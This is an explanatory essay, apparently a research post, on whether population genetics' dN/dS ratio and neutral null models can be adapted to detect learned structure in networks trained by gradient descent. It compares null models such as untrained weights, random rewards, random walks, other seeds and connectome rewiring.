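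The ratio can also be below 1 when some mutations are helpful, if many others are harmful. *The rate of adaptive evolution in animal mitochondria* therefore compares the observed ratio with the ratio expected from harmful and neutral mutations alone. If the expected ratio were 0.4 in the example, helpful mutations would account for the remaining 0.1, or a fifth of the protein-altering substitutions. Biologists can also test for selection on individual branches of a family tree or subsets of a protein's amino acids, as Álvarez-Carretero, Kapli and Yang (2023) explain in *Beginner's Guide on the Use of PAML to Detect Positive Selection*.

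### What makes synonymous sites a good reference

Synonymous sites lie among the protein-altering ones, often in the same codon, so copying errors affect both at about the same rate. Soni and colleagues say the advantage of using neutral sites within genes is that they probably have the same rates of mutation and recombination (the exchange of segments between a pair of chromosomes) as the selected sites beside them. Synonymous changes also have little effect on fitness, at least to a first approximation.

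Selection on neighbouring sites does not spoil the comparison, because it changes how much neutral variation a population contains but not the long-term rate of neutral substitution. A helpful mutation carries nearby neutral variants along as it spreads, and a harmful one removes them as it disappears. Selection therefore influences which of the 2N copies becomes the ancestor of all later ones, but a new neutral mutation is equally likely to arise in any copy, so its average chance of fixation is still 1/(2N).

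Fruit flies provide evidence for this. Variants stay together longer where recombination is rare, so selection on one site affects more of its neighbours. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) reports that such regions have very little variation within a species, but that differences between species do not depend on the local rate of recombination. Blind mutation thus keeps dS usable even when selection acts on sites near the synonymous ones.

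### The search for a reference in a network

Directions with no gradient meet the requirement of not affecting the training loss. But plain gradient descent never moves the weights along them, so dS would be zero and dN/dS would be undefined. Weight decay does move the weights along these directions, but at a rate that depends on the decay strength the engineer sets and the size of the starting weights.

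Symmetry directions look more promising because the architecture determines in advance which changes leave the output the same, much as the genetic code determines which mutations are synonymous. But SGD pushes the weights along these directions, and how far depends on where they start. In the ab model, the imbalance between the two weights shrinks steadily if training starts at (3, 1) but stays at zero if it starts at the balance point. The direction is equally neutral in both runs, but the first would give a high dS and the second a dS of zero.

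That leaves directions along which the slopes of different examples cancel. SGD can wander randomly along these, so they have a rate of change, but the rate varies between directions. Suppose two such directions have no curvature, and the slopes of single examples have a variance of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. With independent draws, the mean squared distance travelled is 100 times greater along the first. The ratio is therefore 100 if the second direction is the reference and 0.01 if the first is. A biologist would read either ratio as strong selection, although the average gradient is zero in both directions.

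AdamW reduces this problem because it moves a weight about equally far whether the noise is weak or strong, but a weight with no gradient still only shrinks.

Changes in a network are also harder to measure. A DNA site either differs between two species or does not, so geneticists can count differences. A weight changes by an amount that depends on the scale of the weights. For example, a ReLU with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2 computes the same function as one with weights of 2 and 1. Raising the output by a tenth through the incoming weight takes a change of 0.1 in the first unit and 0.2 in the second. One could instead measure changes by their effect on the output, but then every movement along a symmetry direction would count as zero.

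### Unused weights change least

A gene that has lost its function changes faster than one that still works, because selection no longer removes its mutations. DNA that has barely changed between distantly related species is therefore probably useful, and biologists look for it to find functional parts of the genome. Plain gradient descent, however, never changes weights that have no use at all.

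The earlier model with the loss (w₁ − 3)² shows the difference. Suppose w₁ starts at its best value of 3, and w₂, which has no effect, starts at 1. Gradient descent changes neither. If someone raised both weights by 0.5, training would bring w₁ back to 3 but leave w₂ at 1.5. Training therefore maintains the value of w₁ but not that of w₂, though comparing the weights before and after ordinary training would not show this.

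The biologist's reading would be correct if the weights changed by blind mutation. Under the rule that Whitelam and colleagues used, with β = 1,000 and mutations of typical size 0.01, w₁ is typically within about 0.02 of 3 after 10,000 generations, while w₂ has drifted about 0.9 from its starting value. The weight that changed little is the one that matters. The reading is reversed under gradient descent because of how gradient descent determines each change, so the reversal would not apply to every neural network.

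*Introspection* (2017) tracked the weights of several small networks as they learned to classify images. Most weights hardly changed, while a very small number changed enormously. A similar pattern in a genome would suggest that selection had preserved most sites and driven rapid change at a few. The same inference could easily be wrong for a network, where weights may hardly change because they are unused or because their starting values were already good enough.

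The biologist's rule cannot simply be reversed either, because the weights that changed most are not necessarily the important ones. SGD can move weights far along a symmetry direction without changing the output, and AdamW can move them far in response to noise alone.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

"Neutral" can mean that a change has no effect on fitness, or that chance alone determines whether it spreads. In neutral theory, the same mutations fit both descriptions. Mutations arise without regard to their effects, and chance sampling acts on every variant, so chance alone determines whether a mutation with no effect on fitness spreads. Biologists can therefore measure the rate of change at sites where mutations don't affect fitness and use it as the rate expected from chance.

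Under gradient descent, a change that has no effect on the output is not necessarily random. Movement along a symmetry direction has no effect on the output, but it is systematic. A weight without a gradient also has no effect, but chance sets only its starting value and does not change it afterward. Minibatch noise can also make an important weight vary randomly around its best value. So whether a weight moves steadily or randomly does not show whether the weight, or the change to it, is useful.

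*Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) identifies the source of this difference in a related model of learning in the brain. The model's equations closely resemble those for mutation and selection. But mutation rates normally do not depend on the genetic state of the individual or population, whereas the learning rule, like gradient descent, responds to the local shape of the fitness landscape.

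In biology, a variant with no effect on fitness can also spread as if it were helpful, for example because a repair process during recombination tends to replace the DNA letters A and T with G and C. Geneticists can treat this as a bias to correct for, because blind mutation and chance sampling still act on the site. A network has no comparable background process left once we account for the systematic push of training.

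### The nearest published attempts

No one appears to have published a dN/dS for a network trained by gradient descent. The closest equivalent comes from genetic programming, in which a population of small computer programs mutates and competes. Researchers in that field have defined a change as synonymous if the program still gives the same outputs on a set of test inputs or, in a simpler version, if its fitness stays the same. The computer records every attempted mutation, so the researchers could divide the number of accepted changes of each kind by the number attempted.

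This ratio behaved as expected. When the survivors of each generation were a random sample, about half the changes of each kind survived, and the ratio stayed near 1. When the programs had to match a fixed formula, the ratio was below 1, and it fell to zero once the whole population had found the solution. Synonymous changes survived at roughly the same rate throughout. The calculation can't be repeated for gradient descent, which makes no trial changes to count.

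A similar ratio should be possible for networks trained by mutation and selection, with the weights of permanently dead units serving as synonymous sites. The survey *Neuroevolution in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported no known work on neutrality in the evolution of deep networks and suggested that neutral mutations ought to help the search. Galván (2021), in *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning*, discusses how they could speed up training under certain conditions. Neither proposal uses neutral mutations as a baseline for detecting selection.

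The post *Price's equation for neural networks* adapts the Price equation, a tool from population genetics, to predict, under idealised assumptions, how any property of a network changes during gradient descent. The adapted equation could help explain why a property changed, but it does not estimate how much the property would have changed without selection for it.

### Biology's baseline is not simple either

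The test has complications in biology too, because synonymous mutations are not always neutral. *Molecular Evolution of Ultraspiracle Protein (USP/RXR) in Insects* notes that they are thought to be under selection in flies, nematode worms and yeast. If selection had prevented half of the synonymous changes in the worked example, leaving 10 instead of 20, the ratio would have been 1, and a constrained protein would have looked unconstrained. The insect study therefore also used models in which dS varies from site to site. The same regions of the protein still had high ratios, so assuming a constant dS had little effect in that case.

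Differences in mutation and recombination rates can cause larger errors. Soni and colleagues simulated genes with mutations of known harmfulness, then used standard programs to estimate that harmfulness from the resulting DNA. Two of the programs, DFE-alpha and Grapes, did well when the rates were constant along the genome. When the rates varied, both programs estimated that most mutations were neutral, whichever mixture of effects the researchers had simulated.

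The ratio dN/dS also depends on population size, because slightly harmful mutations become fixed more often in a small population than in a large one. When a population grows or shrinks, the ratio takes time to adjust. Müller, Kaj and Mugal (2022) point out in *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* that dN/dS reflects all the substitutions accumulated since two species separated, including those from before the change in size.

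The usual reading of dN/dS fails within a single population, where most differences between individuals are variants that may still disappear. Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2008) show in *The Population Genetics of dN/dS* that the ratio then responds only weakly to the strength of selection. Even strong selection for new variants may not raise it above 1. *Multi-Parameter Genomic Evolution of SARS-CoV-2 Across Ten US States* therefore compares trends in the ratio between periods and places rather than using 1 as the dividing line.

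Geneticists have other tests for single populations, many of which look for an unusual number of rare or common variants. Population history can affect these tests in the same way as selection. In *Population History and Natural Selection Shape Patterns of Genetic Variation*, Akey, Eberle and colleagues (2004) sequenced 132 genes in 24 African-Americans and 23 European-Americans. After correction for the number of tests, 22 genes in the European-American sample appeared to be under selection when compared with a neutral population of constant size. They then repeated the tests with four other population histories, including a temporary fall in numbers about 40,000 years ago. Only eight genes were significant under all five histories. Four of those eight lie side by side on one chromosome, so a single episode of selection may explain all four. No gene in the African-American sample was significant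 under all five histories.

Many geneticists now build a fuller baseline before they look for helpful mutations. It includes changes in population size and background selection, which is the loss of neutral variation when selection removes harmful mutations nearby. Comeron (2017), in *Background selection as null hypothesis in population genomics*, argues that background selection belongs in the null hypothesis because harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones. In two studies of fruit flies, which measured the fit in different ways, background selection accounted for 59 and 42 per cent of the differences in genetic variation between stretches of 100,000 DNA letters. Regions that stand out from this baseline are better candidates for other kinds of selection.

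Johri, Stephan and Jensen (2022) argue in *Soft selective sweeps* that researchers cannot skip this work by picking out the most extreme regions of a genome. Every distribution has tails, so treating the top 1 per cent as evidence of selection will produce candidates even in a purely neutral genome. They were responding to claims that helpful mutations had recently swept through many parts of the fruit fly genome. When they added harmful mutations and realistic recombination rates to a neutral model, its average prediction moved close to what the earlier researchers had observed.

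Some species may have too little DNA unaffected by selection to reconstruct their population history. According to Soni and colleagues, the fruit fly may be one of them, because so much of its genome is functional and selection also affects so many neighbouring sites. Many viruses have the same problem because almost their entire genome is functional. Geneticists then estimate population history and selection together by simulating many combinations of the two and keeping those that produce data like the real data. This takes a lot of computation and has so far required simple histories, such as a single change in population size. But the simulations can still let mutations arise blindly and apply chance sampling to all of them, including those with no effect, so geneticists can calculate a neutral expectation even when there are no neutral sites where they could measure it.

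## Possible null models for a trained network, and what each one tests

When geneticists have no neutral sites to measure, they can simulate a genome without the kind of selection they are looking for. Researchers can do something similar with a network by comparing it with one that lacks a suspected cause. But several things shape a trained network, including its architecture, starting weights, data and optimiser, and each way of making the comparison removes a different one. There are at least six candidates for such a null model:

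| Null model | What is random | What stays fixed | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | The weights | Architecture, test inputs, method of analysis | Did training produce the feature? | Any effect of training counts, including that of noise |
| Shuffled labels or random rewards | The link between questions and correct answers | Architecture, optimiser, inputs, number of steps | Did the feature require correct feedback? | Training has systematic effects even without correct feedback |
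| Random walk | The direction of each step | The number and length of the steps | Is the path more structured than random steps would make it? | A network can learn while its path looks random |
| Other seeds | Starting weights and order of the data | Everything else | Does the feature recur, or was it an accident of one run? | All the runs share the optimiser's systematic pushes |
| Symmetric copies | The choice among weight settings with the same outputs | The function the network computes | Does the finding depend on which of these settings the network has? | Some measurements are the same for every copy |
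| The optimiser's own spread | The gradients | Learning rate, weight decay, number of steps | Are the weights larger than noise would make them? | Weight sizes do not show what the weights do |

Null models based on random weights, random walks or symmetric copies need no further training, but those based on shuffled labels or other seeds require training the model again for every comparison. Doing that 99 times for a large language model would be too expensive for anyone.

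### Untrained weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on the inner workings of networks, where common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

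The proposed remedy is to score the explanation on the trained network, then apply the same method to B networks with the same architecture but random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If there are 99 random networks and none matches the trained network's score, p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If four of them matched it, p would be 0.05. The 1 added to the top and bottom counts the trained network itself. If training did not affect the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first by chance one time in 100.

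The number of random networks also limits how small p can get. If a researcher tests 12 layers separately and uses the simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by 12, the smallest corrected p-value possible with 99 random networks is 0.12. Reaching 0.05 would take 239 random networks.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

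A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, and randomised only the later layers. A probe then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent by the last layer, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Because the embeddings stayed fixed, the experiment measured what the later layers add. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model had learned any geography at all.

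Scoring higher than untrained networks shows only that training had some effect. Suppose the score is the typical size of the weights. In an earlier example, AdamW's noise alone roughly doubled the size of weights that started at 0.02. All 99 untrained networks would still have weights of about 0.02, so p would be 0.01 for a network that had learned nothing. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would avoid this particular error, because it destroys their arrangement but keeps their sizes.

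### Shuffled labels and random rewards

Training on shuffled labels keeps the optimiser and the inputs but removes the link between each input and its correct label. It can also change how balanced the network's weights are, although balance makes no difference to the output. In the ab model, SGD removes the imbalance much faster with shuffled labels if they leave much larger residuals than true labels do. The two trained networks would then differ greatly in balance.

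In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to give rewards at random. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of a language model's answers gets a reward, and GRPO then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The rewards don't depend on what the answers contain, so on average the pushes towards and away from any answer cancel. One would expect the weights to change at random, with no systematic improvement.

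Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from random rewards.

They attribute the improvement to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. A common limit is 20 per cent either way, and once a token passes it, clipping blocks further pushes in the same direction. A token with probability 0.5 can pass either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6. A token with probability 0.9 can pass the lower limit of 0.72, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks some of the pushes that would make this token less likely and none that would make it more likely, so the pushes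 no longer cancel.

On this account, training amplifies what the model already tends to do, and Qwen tends to solve problems by writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65 per cent before training to over 90 per cent after training with spurious rewards. Accuracy rose along with it.

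*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also finds that clipping favours likely tokens, but argues that it brings out memorised answers. Qwen had probably seen the MATH-500 problems, so the correct answers already had a high probability. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that this kind of training activates memorised data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, cites strong evidence that Qwen had seen the problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, and Llama for 3.8 per cent. The gains also largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition.

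*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether clipping bias provides a meaningful learning signal. A third explanation is that the bias is too small to matter much, and that the outcome depends on how good the model already is. Random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it gives few wrong answers for them to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

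Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that neither memorisation nor the quality of a model's answers can be the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of the main stage of pretraining and the other trained on 5 billion further tokens of more carefully chosen text. Each version generated a set of answers. They then trained both versions on both sets, with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

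| Answers written by | Version trained | Accuracy at start (%) | Best run (%) | Average gain (points) | Average gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The later version gained more on average from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained. But the run that reached 80 per cent accounts for nearly all of its group's average gain. The later version's gain on its own answers is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on a single run. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" as the highest expected performance that a given set of training methods can achieve. By that definition, the reachability in the second row is 18 per cent, not 80.

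An average gain doesn't prove that the weights moved systematically, either. Accuracy is a nonlinear function of the weights, so random movement that averages zero can still change average accuracy. A model that starts at 13.5 per cent accuracy also has far more room to rise than to fall.

A null model that randomises only the reward keeps one of the causes of improvement. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but the prompt can still elicit a useful way of answering, which training can then strengthen. Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 that initially scored 20.5 per cent, with 32 seeds for each condition. They also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run reached 68.5 per cent. When they randomised the whole prompt, every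 recorded score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

### Random walks

Researchers often summarise the path of training with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the path varies most. The first two directions typically account for most of the variation, even in networks with millions of weights. This could suggest that training takes place in a small, special part of parameter space.

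Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk gives the same impression. With very many dimensions and steps, component k accounts for a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. The steps have no preferred direction, but each one remains part of every later position. Positions far apart in time therefore differ by many steps, and the first component mainly separates early positions from late ones.

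They compared this with ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, recording its weights for 1,500 consecutive steps at the start, in the middle and at the end of training. The shares generally followed the random-walk pattern, except that the first component's share was larger, particularly at the end. A random walk with even a small steady push would produce this. If every step includes a constant part one twentieth as long as its random part, the first component's share over 1,500 steps is about 85 per cent, compared with 61 per cent without the push.

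A low-dimensional path is therefore weak evidence that training has found any special structure, and a path that resembles a random walk is equally weak evidence that the network has only moved at random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also trained a linear model with 10,000 weights, whose steps shrank exponentially. Its path was very similar to that of a random walk with steps that shrank at the same rate, even though the model was learning a definite set of weights. Evolution strategies are an even clearer case, since Hoy and colleagues' models learned their tasks while moving almost exactly as far as a random walk would have.

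### Other seeds and symmetric copies

Training again with a different seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data. If a feature appears in one run and not in the others, it probably arose by chance. This check works only if researchers look at all the runs. When results follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 runs is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, even if the runs differ only by chance.

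Agreement between seeds can also mislead. In the ab model, SGD pushes runs with different starting weights towards equal weights, so an observer might conclude that the task requires equal weights, when any pair with the same product would work as well. Two runs can also differ in ways that don't matter, such as the orientation of a hidden layer. Biologists can predict from population size how far isolated populations should diverge at neutral sites, but the spread between seeds usually has to be measured.

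Symmetric copies remove this second kind of difference. A researcher can reorder a network's hidden units or, in some architectures, rotate its internal activity, and adjust the next layer to compensate. The output stays the same, so if a finding changes, it depended on the arrangement rather than the function. *The Dead Salmons* includes random rotations among its possible nulls and notes that they take very little compute.

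Rotations are useful only for testing claims about particular coordinates, such as the claim that a single unit responds to a single concept. They can't test an ordinary linear probe, because its weights can rotate to match, giving the same accuracy on every rotated copy. Since ties count as matches in the p-value, 99 rotated copies give p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1 however much the network has learned.

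A scaling factor can be any positive number, so a researcher who makes copies by rescaling has to choose a range, and the p-value can depend on that choice. Reordering avoids this problem because a layer of 10 units has a finite number of orderings, and the researcher can choose among them with equal probability. A network that SGD has brought to its balance point would also stand out among its rescaled copies because the optimiser pushed it there, rather than because the task required it.

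### The optimiser's own spread

In the language model that Ding trained, the weights grew to almost exactly the size that AdamW's noise alone would have given them. This growth looks like a large effect of learning if the null model is an untrained network, but a null model that includes the optimiser's noise leaves almost none of it to explain.

This baseline applies only to sizes and distances, and two networks with weights of the same size can compute entirely different functions. It also doesn't explain why a weight is well below the calculated spread. Useful gradients may be holding the weight in place, or it may belong to a dead unit and have no gradient.

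### When a stricter null changes the result

Two recent studies show how much a result can depend on what the null model holds fixed. Both use a fruit fly's connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in its brain, to test whether the fly's actual wiring works better than random wiring.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a simulated fly visual system with 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million connections to detect which way an edge was moving. The first null model had the same number of nodes and connections, but random wiring. After five training steps, the connectome-constrained network had a loss of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network. Its average activity was also much lower, at 0.66 compared with 1.86.

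But both networks started from weights that Dhiman had trained on the connectome, which gave the connectome network a head start. When both started from the same random initialisation instead, the random network's loss was lower by 0.002, and the difference in activity shrank from 1.21 to 0.03. Dhiman then made the null stricter by swapping the ends of connections, so that every node kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The small difference in activity then reversed direction.

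This last step is less conclusive than it seems, because comparing the connectome with a null so similar to it could fail to detect a real effect of the wiring. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps, each of which changed two connections, so at least two thirds of the original wiring was still in place. The result for loss doesn't have this weakness, since the advantage had already disappeared against fully random wiring, but it covers only the first 5 to 10 steps of training.

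In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026), the weaker null model made the real wiring look worse. Park used a compressed connectome with 512 groups of neurons to control simulated animals that searched for food. The animals evolved by mutation and selection, without gradient descent, for 600 generations in four environments, with ten seeds. At the last measurement, animals with the real wiring scored 0.22 and 0.20 fitness units lower than those with two standard kinds of random wiring.

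The random wiring sent nearly 11 per cent of the smell neurons' output directly to neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the connectome. Park therefore built two stricter nulls that kept every connection from the senses and to the movement neurons, and randomised only the wiring in between. The connectome was ahead of one by 0.002 and behind the other by 0.074, both within the 0.10 that Park had set as the largest difference to treat as equivalent.

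To check that the shortcuts were responsible, Park added them to the connectome, which raised its fitness by 0.61. Rewiring the same boundary without creating shortcuts changed fitness by only 0.007. This intervention is stronger evidence than the comparison of nulls alone because it separates the effect of the shortcuts from the effect of rewiring the boundary. However, the advantage appeared late in evolution, and fitness averaged over the whole run, Park's planned main measure, did not differ detectably from that of any of the nulls.

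Park's results also show why the number of seeds matters. In one environment, one of the stricter nulls was ahead of the connectome by 0.26 over the first ten seeds, but behind it by 0.03 over ten more.

### Does the optimiser belong in the null model?

Researchers building a null model for gradient descent must similarly decide whether to include the optimiser's systematic effects. The case for including them resembles that for including background selection in genetics. SGD pushes layers towards balance and AdamW gives noisy weights a typical size on almost any task. Researchers using a null without these effects would mistake them for something the network had learned from its data.

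Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) dealt with a similar problem in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, which measures how two sources provide information about a target. In a simple example, adding noise made the sources seem to switch from complementing to repeating each other, although the relationship between them had not changed. They therefore compare each system with random systems whose sources provide the same total information about the target. By the same reasoning, a researcher looking for learned structure should compare a network with others that have undergone the same optimiser effects.

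On the other hand, the researcher may want to explain the optimiser itself. In Damian and colleagues' experiment, for instance, label noise brought a poorly trained network close to normal accuracy. A null model with the same noise would have improved too, so the comparison would not have shown the effect. Detecting it requires a null model without the noise, such as gradient descent on all the data with unchanged labels.

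The analogy with background selection also has a weakness. Geneticists can model harmful mutations at neighbouring sites separately from the site they are studying, but the optimiser's push along symmetry directions comes from the same gradients that train the network on its task. This is why Kunin and colleagues needed gradient sizes recorded during training to predict most of the push. Shuffling the labels changes those gradients and therefore the push, so this null cannot remove the learning without also changing the optimiser's effects. AdamW's noise spread is easier to include because its size hardly depends on the strength of the gradients.

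Park points out that such a comparison tests the properties that the randomisation changed. The null should therefore keep the optimiser when the claim is that a feature came from the data, and leave out SGD's noise when the claim is that this noise made a network generalise. For most claims about what a network has learned, keeping the optimiser is safer, because leaving it out produces false discoveries, whereas keeping it may hide an effect that a second comparison can recover.

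Using several nulls can also help separate the causes of an improvement. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards would account for the whole gain of 29.1 points if the null were the model before training, but for only 7.7 points if the null were the model trained with random rewards. That division applies to one model and one set of problems. If a model gained nothing from random rewards, correct rewards would account for its entire improvement under either null.
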